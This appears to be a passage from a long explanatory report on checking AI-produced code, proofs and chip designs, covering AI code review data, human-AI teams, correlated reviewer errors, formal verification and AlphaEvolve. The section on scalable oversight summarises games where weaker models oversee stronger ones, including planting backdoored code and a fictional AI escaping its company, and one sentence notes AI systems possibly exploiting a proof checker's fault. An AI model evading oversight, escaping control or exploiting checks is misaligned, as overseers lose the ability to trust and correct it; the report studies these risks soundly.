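Agents can, however, do better when they get a correct verdict from outside. Cuadron and Gupta gave them projects of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Without feedback, the agents completed 51 per cent of the projects. When they learned after each failed request only that the check had failed, and had one chance to fix the code, they completed 59 per cent. A person at the shop could give the same feedback without reading any code, by trying the refund page and seeing the wrong amount.

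AI comments may also direct human reviewers to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI review agents, cites a controlled experiment with expert developers. Those who had AI-generated reviews found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones, saved no time and felt no more confident.

### What developers do with the suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI reviewers at work. It covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on a particular block of changed code.

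More than 95 per cent of the AI agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did both too, but they also asked questions and requested clarification to understand the change. These made up 31 per cent of their comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on code from agents. Before suggesting anything, one reviewer asked why the author was removing a component. People also told colleagues about the project's conventions, which AI reviewers rarely did. At least 85 per cent of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment.

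Many comments included replacement code that the author could adopt directly:

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted, calculated from the rows above | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Average change in lines of code per adopted suggestion | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Average change in complexity per adopted suggestion | −0.063 | +0.044 |

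Developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but the AI reviewers made six suggestions for each one adopted, while people made fewer than two. Developers therefore have to read five AI suggestions they won't use for each one they adopt, or read the suggestions less carefully.

A low adoption rate can understate how often an AI reviewer finds real problems. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7 per cent were incorrect or would have broken the code, and 16.4 per cent were unnecessary. But for another 24 per cent, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer may well have found a real problem.

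The complexity measure in the table counts the separate routes a program can take, and each "if" adds roughly one. At the average rates, 1,000 adopted AI suggestions would add 44 routes and 241 lines, while 1,000 adopted human suggestions would remove 63 routes and add 87 lines. Some of the extra complexity may be worthwhile, since checking for a missing payment, for example, requires another "if", but it leaves more for the next reviewer to understand. The researchers did not measure whether either kind of suggestion made the programs more reliable.

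These records predate the current models, and some comments from human accounts may have come from AI. But more recent evidence also gives little sign that AI review eases the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. AI review may still help them, because overloaded teams have the most reason to adopt it and might have struggled more without it.

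### When people and AI do worse together

A person and an AI reviewer may work poorly together even if each is good at finding faults. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many kinds of work, and in almost all of them the person made the final decision.

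People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams did 0.46 better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same research group, with the same set-up and an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time:

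| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews were not much better than chance, and they overruled the AI too often when it was right. If AI reviewers become better than people at finding faults, giving people the final decision could therefore let more faults through, on average, than leaving it to the AI.

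That would not settle whether to keep the person. These experiments mostly measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, while a company may want a reviewer to stop a rare disaster or notice that the AI has started to behave strangely. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having for that purpose, but someone would have to show that they can do it.

The same pattern holds for newer AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

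Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review. Teams tended to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone when people received feedback on the outcome as well as the AI's explanations, but tended to fall short when people received explanations without feedback. Code reviewers usually work without such feedback, since they see the AI's explanation immediately but may never learn whether the change they approved was faulty.

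Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were significantly more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors, which cancelled each other out.

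### When two reviewers share a blind spot

Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of faults will both miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent.

The figure is higher when they tend to miss the same faults. Let *p* be the share that each reviewer misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is:

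*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. For 1,000 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 200, the results are:

| Correlation | Share that both miss | Faults the second reviewer adds | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 200 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many faults get past both as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The company would catch more faults with an independent second reviewer, as long as that reviewer missed fewer than 60 per cent of them.

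Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

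The 60 per cent figure measures agreement only when both models are wrong, and choosing an answer is different from noticing a bug, so the figure is not a value for *r*. It does show that buying a reviewer from another company does not guarantee independence.

Using models from the same company to write and review code is riskier still. If the writing model has learned something false about how refunds work, the reviewing model may have learned it too from the same training data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself.

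At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. The company describes the bugs in its retrospective test as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote. The test cannot rule out that Claude might catch a smaller share of the bugs in its own code, and the estimate of a third becomes less relevant as people write less of the code.

There is little evidence from actual software projects. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an AI agent, and in 94 per cent of them the same agent did both. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely show which model is behind a product. It proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests to test whether more varied reviewers miss fewer of the same faults.

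In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded some records because of doubts about where they came from, so the result is only suggestive.

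Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that human reviewers' errors are not fully independent of an AI system's either. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the AI's verdict so that it doesn't sway them, but they would lose most of the time that AI review is supposed to save.

### When the overseer is weaker than the system it checks

AI critics would be most useful for overseeing systems that are more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one by having AI models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it.

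The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance when the ratings are equal, about 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind, and about 1 per cent when it is 800 points behind.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured by how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. They describe the relationship as a line with three parts. The line starts flat, because a model too weak to play gains nothing from being slightly more capable. It then rises steadily, and flattens again once the model plays as well as anyone can. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra intelligence doesn't help a player who already never loses.

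As models improve, oversight gets easier if the overseers gain more from general ability than the models they oversee, and harder if they gain less. In a debate game, judges improved with general ability, while the debaters trying to persuade them did not. In a game about harmful flaws in short programs, the models planting flaws gained more from general ability than the models looking for them, because stronger models produced more flaws that worked rather than because they hid them better.

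Engels and colleagues then estimated how likely oversight would be to succeed if it proceeded in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. Using more steps narrows the gap at each one, which makes each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Five steps that each had a 90 per cent chance of success would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps, for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times out of eleven.

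| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful flaw in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The debate result is the least impressive relative to chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

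These figures are not forecasts for real companies. The researchers told the models to play hostile roles, and another model decided who had won the wargame. The planted flaws were often obvious to people. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that the lines keep rising at the same rate beyond the models tested. The more lasting lesson is that both the size of the gap and the choice of task matter, since some tasks favour the overseer much more than others. No person acted as an overseer, but human abilities do not rise with each new model, so people will depend increasingly on AI systems to do the checking.

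### Whether the person is judging or ratifying

A reviewer who confirms that "/safedir-old" gets through the check is still using their own judgment, because although the critic directed their attention, they verified the fault themselves and could have rejected the comment. A reviewer who accepts the warning about double charges because the critic is usually right is only approving its conclusion.

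When the critic finds nothing, the reviewer has no criticism to judge. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and a team uses one of the lenient models from Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Even if the model accepted every correct change, between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the changes it approved would be faulty, hardly less than the 10 per cent before AI review. The reviewer can read an approved change as carefully as if there had been no AI review, or let it through because the model approved it. Scalable oversight does not make the careful reading any quicker, and reviewers are more tempted to skip it as the queue grows.

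People can still judge design and intent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes reviewers moving towards these questions, such as whether the shop should offer store credit and what a fair refund would be. People may be better placed than a model to answer them. But a reviewer who decides how refunds should work and leaves the details to AI has judged the plan but is only rubber-stamping the code, unless something other than a model's opinion, such as an independent test or a machine-checked proof, shows that the code matches the plan.

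A company can test whether its reviewers judge the AI's comments or just accept them by occasionally adding a false but plausible criticism. Reviewers who judge the comments will reject most of the false ones. If most of the false criticisms lead to changes in the code, the AI reviewer is making the decisions, even though a person approves the code.

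## Machine-checked proofs in place of reading the code

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only the ones somebody tested.

Suppose the online shop needs a program that sorts a list of prices from lowest to highest. Someone first writes the specification, which has to define "sorted" exactly. A person or an AI system then writes the program. A simple program takes the prices one at a time and inserts each in order among those it has already sorted.

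The proof has to show that this works for a list of any length. It can do so by showing that the prices handled so far are always in order. This is obviously true when only one price has been handled, and inserting each new price in its proper place keeps it true. It is therefore still true after the last price, when the whole list has been handled.

Finally, a checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing such proofs, each have a small checker at their core.

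A proof can be checked without knowing how it was produced. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the agent will have to try again. An AI critic may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, but a checker applies the same rules to every proof. The checker could itself contain a fault, and Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether an AI system might have exploited one.

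Someone still has to read the specification to make sure it describes what the shop wanted, because the checker only compares the program with the specification.

### What "sorted" has to mean

Suppose the specification for sorting a shop's price list requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two prices in the wrong order. The checker would correctly accept a proof of this, but the price list would be blank.

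A better specification has two requirements:

- No price in the output is higher than a price that comes after it.
- Every price appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

Each requirement rules out programs that the other allows:

| What the program does | Output for 3, 1, 3 | In order? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Returns an empty list | Nothing | Yes | No |
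| Drops repeated prices | 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| Returns the list unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |

Even this specification leaves out speed, which the shop also cares about. A program could meet both requirements by trying every arrangement of the prices until it found one in order, but with 20 prices that could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second.

Refunds have the same problem. In the store-credit example, the rule that a customer never gets back more than they paid was enough to expose the agent's $50 error. But it would be useless as a complete specification, because a program that never refunds anyone also satisfies it.

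### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For decades, most software projects did not use formal verification because writing the proofs was too expensive. A famous exception is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument.

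In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a much larger effort with Theorem, a verification start-up. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications so that a proof would cover all inputs up to a set size, rather than only those a fuzzer happened to generate.

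EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Rocq's checker confirmed the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take a person about 25 years of full-time work. The project is therefore only useful if people can safely leave the proofs unread.

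Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. A program with such a bug can't be correctly proven never to crash, so Claude had to patch the code first. The proof therefore covers only the patched version and doesn't protect a company that still runs the old one.

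Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the first figure is elapsed time and the second is labour. More importantly, the seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. Such a proof would hold even for an image library that returned a blank picture for every file. Claude did prove something closer to the seL4 result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, showing that it follows the published standard.

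The modest goal is also a major reason the project could grow so quickly. "Does not crash" means much the same thing for every library, so people can examine that requirement once and reuse it. They could not do this for refund rules, which differ from shop to shop.

### What the proofs assume about the computer

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a computer. In Anthropic's model, each program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and keeps all the code it needs in a single file. It runs on a RISC-V chip under a simplified description of Linux. The shop's servers probably differ from the model in all these ways. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the usual families of chips, and load some of the code from separate files.

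Extending such proofs to more common processors takes considerable work. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete program on an x86 chip. A routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in a simple RISC-V version, but 316 in the version Leip's team at the security firm Zellic had to analyse. Their proof assumes one particular processor and no outside interference with the program. It also doesn't rule out a crash during startup, before the program reaches its main part. Leip discloses these limits, but a customer who heard only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not expect them.

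Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved. He points out that even seL4 had bugs, although experts had reviewed it extensively and other systems had been built on it. Hardware can also fail in ways that no model includes. Engineers can prove properties of a chip's design, but the proof cannot guarantee that every chip is manufactured correctly.

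Anthropic's team at least proved its results about the compiled program, the instructions that the chip runs. Many people instead ask an AI system to write a simplified mathematical description of their code and then prove things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that the description may be wrong. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a real database, works. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

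### How often specifications are wrong

Specifications written by AI are often wrong. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for generating verified code. On a set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no statement of what the result should be. For these programs, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program would eventually finish, and the method relied on ordinary tests to check the answers.

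Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which forces every proof to refer to a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. They give the example of a program meant to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

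Other specifications fail because they assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A refund program would have the same problem if its proof assumed that every order total was below zero.

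Code that already contains a fault can mislead the model that writes its specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), researchers gave models faulty programs along with a description of what the programs should do. The models wrote a specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. Many of the faulty programs failed verification, but when one passed, it was more often because the specification had copied the fault than because the specification was too weak. At the shop, the specification would require the wrong $50 refund, and a valid proof would then show that the code pays it.

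People make these mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit by AI agents of 161 problems used to test systems that write verified code. The audit found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, and the people who built the collection had accepted all 80. A company that asks a busy engineer to approve a page of logical notation should not expect much better, and the engineer may approve it as reflexively as a permission prompt.

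### Using AI to write and test specifications

Kleppmann accepts that when proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification. Optimists reply that a specification is much shorter than the program and its proof, and that AI can help people test it.

One method is to try the specification on examples with known answers. For the returned item in the store-credit example, it should accept a credit of $40 and reject both $50 and $0. A specification that requires only "no more than the customer paid" would accept $0, so that example would reveal the gap. A manager who understands refunds can supply these answers even if they can't read the notation.

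*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to 110 programs. The existing tests reliably exposed wrong or incomplete specifications. For four programs with subtler errors, the researchers added examples that a good specification should reject, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the resulting error messages to repair all four. Having another model judge the result works less well. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications caught errors that AI judges had missed, and Tolmach and Klaus cite a study where such judges missed a quarter of the failures.

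Another way to test a specification is to damage the program on purpose and count how many of the damaged versions still pass. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses this approach with a program that swaps capital and small letters. An AI-written specification for it covered only small letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed. On a scale where higher is better, this specification scored 0.36, an exact one 0.94 and an empty one 0.09. A low score is a sign that something is missing from the specification, but it doesn't identify what to add.

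Anthropic's project included a similar test on a larger scale. Claude wrote a program that runs part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both Claude's version and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the disagreements were known oddities.

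These methods address much of the worry about careless specifications, because the worst mistakes, such as an empty list or a refund of nothing, fail on almost any example. They help less when nobody thinks of the right example. If the shop's manager forgets that customers can return an item bought with two vouchers, the specification may be wrong about that case, and the proof will then guarantee the wrong behaviour every time. An AI system could suggest cases the manager has forgotten, but a person who knows the business has to decide the right refund.

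### Correct, but not yet understood

Mathematics offers a clear case of people trusting a result before they understand it. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) announced in November that a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved it. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

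The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random 0s and 1s. The difficulty of a question is measured by how many times a computer has to read from the string to answer it. After *T* reads, a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits whose degree *d* is at most 2*T*. If the polynomial's value has variance *v* across all possible strings, then by the theorem at least one bit's influence on it is at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*. An ordinary computer can therefore read the influential bits one after another until the rest barely matter. For nearly all strings, this lets it estimate the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more reads.

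Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) before he had understood the proof himself. He believed it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. In 2019 he had written about an earlier human attempt at a proof, which turned out to contain an error of the kind a checker is very good at catching.

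Four researchers who had settled a special case a few months earlier added something that Lean could not, a shorter explanation for others to learn from. Understanding a theorem also matters for knowing what it implies. This one rules out only one type of advantage that quantum computers might have over ordinary ones, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect the famous quantum method for factoring large numbers. Yet after the announcement, one computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", meaning the hope that quantum computers will outperform ordinary ones.

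Knowing that code is correct may be enough to run it, but not to change it. If the shop decides to refund delivery charges as well, someone has to work out which parts of the old specification no longer apply. An AI system can rewrite the code and prove the new version correct, but if nobody at the shop understands how refunds work, nobody will notice a mistake in the new specification. Aaronson says the flood of solved problems tires him, and he wonders when, if ever, people will have time to digest them. In mathematics, that delay mostly means going without insight, but a company may already be running code that nobody there understands.

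### Goals that nobody can state exactly

Some goals are too vague to prove anything about. Keles compares software to a car, where the engine has exact requirements but no formula describes a good seat. The shop can prove that its refund page calculates the right amount, but not that customers will find the page clear.

The same difficulty affects AI laboratories. Suppose an agent proposes a change to how a company trains its next model, and the company wants a proof that the change will leave the model honest. The proof would need a precise definition of honesty, such as never asserting what the model believes to be false. But a model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet state exactly which patterns in those numbers amount to a belief, so the company cannot write the claim in a form that a proof checker could verify.

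The company could instead require something easier to state, such as a score of at least 99 per cent on a set of questions about honesty. It could check this by running the test, without any proof, but the model might still deceive people in situations the questions left out. Like the requirement that a list be in order, this requirement is exact and easy to check but leaves out most of what people want.

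Proof can still protect parts of the process. A laboratory might prove that a training program reads only approved data, or that an agent's sandbox has no route to the internet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives formal verification this limited role in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Verification can support claims about specified safety or containment properties, provided the mathematical model matches the real system. Researchers still need experiments and human judgment to assess whether the next model is honest, and faster proofs do not speed up that judgment.

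## Chip and circuit designs produced by AI

A proof lets people rely on code they have not read, though they could still read it and work out how it works. But engineers can examine every part of some computer-designed circuits and still not know why the circuit works, so a reviewer has to judge the design by what it does.

### A circuit that relied on disconnected parts

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early case. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rewire, and let a program search for the wiring in a corner of 100 cells. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation and connect to its four neighbours,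 and 1,800 bits set the whole arrangement.

The task would have been easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none. The cells react roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible. The search worked like this:

- The program made 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone.
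- It scored each circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
- It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones, mostly by combining higher-scoring strings and flipping about three bits in each.
- It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The final circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltages over time. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

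An engineer reviewing the circuit diagram would have had good reason to delete those cells, but deleting them would have stopped the circuit from working properly. The diagram treats each cell as a logic gate that produces a 0 or a 1, but a cell is physically a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. The search had kept whatever arrangement of transistors scored well.

Thompson's tests showed that the circuit worked on that part of that chip, at temperatures within about 5°C of 31°C. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, but only 100 more generations of the search produced a perfect circuit there. Thompson expected similar trouble on other chips of the same type, since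 no two are exactly alike. He planned to run later searches on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages.

The automatic test also missed some damage when Thompson held cells constant. For several cells in one corner, the individual losses were too small for the test to detect, but the combined loss was quite noticeable once he held them all constant. He had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch it. A company could accumulate similar undetected damage if it accepts a long series of small AI-proposed changes because each one passes its test.

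Thompson pointed out that human designers avoid such surprises by breaking a system into parts they can understand and restricting how the parts interact. This makes a circuit reviewable, but it also rules out many circuits that would work, perhaps including smaller ones.

### Radio chips designed from the desired result

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, working with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has made a similar case for wireless chips. The group's *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes how engineers usually start with a familiar template and adjust it through slow trial and error or from experience. Sengupta writes in the abstract for an IEEE SSCS talk that there is no reason to believe this conventional approach is optimal.

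*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works backwards from the behaviour an engineer wants. The engineer specifies that behaviour as scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection leaves at each of the others. For each pair of connections, the parameter is the height of the outgoing wave divided by that of the incoming wave, and its square is the share of power that gets through. A device that splits a signal equally between two outputs without loss needs a value of about 0.707 for each, because 0.707² is about 0.5.

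An evolutionary algorithm generates many variations of a structure, a neural network predicts the scattering parameters of each, and the search keeps those closest to the target. The shapes need not resemble textbook designs. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the method reduces weeks of highly skilled work to hours, and MathWorks adds that some of the resulting structures could not be created with existing approaches.

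The researchers manufactured a handful of the designs. These worked, "but in mysterious ways", according to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, a summary of the research. This is good evidence that an unexplained design can work when built. But a handful of successes gives little idea of how often the method fails, particularly if the researchers manufactured only the most promising designs.

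Sengupta told Electronics For You, in *AI-Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*, that people remain essential because the AI can produce efficient configurations but also flawed ones, including elements that don't function as intended. One likely reason for the flaws is that the search selects whatever shapes the neural network rates highly, including those it overrates. If only 10 of 10,000 shapes would work, and the network approves all 10 but also wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the rest, then about half of the roughly 20 shapes it approves will be useless.

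A person can catch these errors without understanding the shapes, by running a full electromagnetic simulation or measuring a finished chip. The physics of such devices is well known, even where nobody can explain in words why one odd shape works better than another. According to AInauten News' *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn't Even Imagine* (2026), the group has since moved towards creating whole radio circuits from a specification. That would leave engineers with fewer familiar parts to inspect.

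### AlphaEvolve's circuit and its scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches by trial and error, but it works on code. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The system keeps only the top-ranked correct programs, as Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*.

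Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had improved an arithmetic circuit for Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip. The circuit multiplies matrices, or tables of numbers, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, that removed unnecessary bits.

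A simpler circuit shows how a bit can be unnecessary. Suppose it multiplies four pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and adds the products. The total is at most 4 × 15 × 15, or 900. Ten bits can hold any number up to 1,023, so if the designers allowed 12, two are always zero and the circuit can be smaller without them. Removing a third bit would cause errors, because nine bits can only hold numbers up to 511. The circuit would still be right for most inputs, so a short test could easily miss the fault.

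A computer could test this small circuit on all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations of its eight inputs in around four seconds, at a billion tests a second. At the same speed, testing all 2⁶⁴ input combinations of a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years. Engineers can instead use equivalence checking, a form of formal verification in which software tries to prove that the old and new circuits give the same output for every input.

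Google DeepMind required the rewrite to pass "robust verification methods" that confirmed it still worked correctly. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the TPU designers validated the change and Google put it into an upcoming chip. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a year later it was using AlphaEvolve regularly for TPU design. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next chip. Engineers need not reject an arithmetic circuit for looking odd if they have proved that its answers are right, though the design may still cause trouble when somebody has to modify it.

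Google DeepMind put more weight on readability when AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule has to avoid stranding resources, as happens when a machine runs out of memory while some of its processor cores are still free. For example, two machines might each have eight free cores, but one has 16 gigabytes of free memory and the other has 64. A new job that needs two cores and 16 gigabytes would use up the first machine's memory and strand its other six cores, so the second machine is the better choice.

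By May 2025, AlphaEvolve's rule had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind also valued the rule for being human-readable code, which made it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

These advantages matter more for scheduling than for multiplication, where each problem has one fixed answer. A good schedule depends on which jobs arrive tomorrow, which machines break and which services the company cares about most, and no test written in advance covers all of that. If jobs start to pile up, an engineer who can read the rule has a chance of seeing why and correcting it. A neural network might have scheduled jobs just as well on past data, but the engineer would have had little information for diagnosing the problem.

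AlphaEvolve has also made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent, VentureBeat reports. The overall saving was smaller because the operation evidently took up only about a twentieth of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. AI is now improving both the chips and the code that Google uses to build its next AI models, and people are accepting many of those improvements based on automatic checks.

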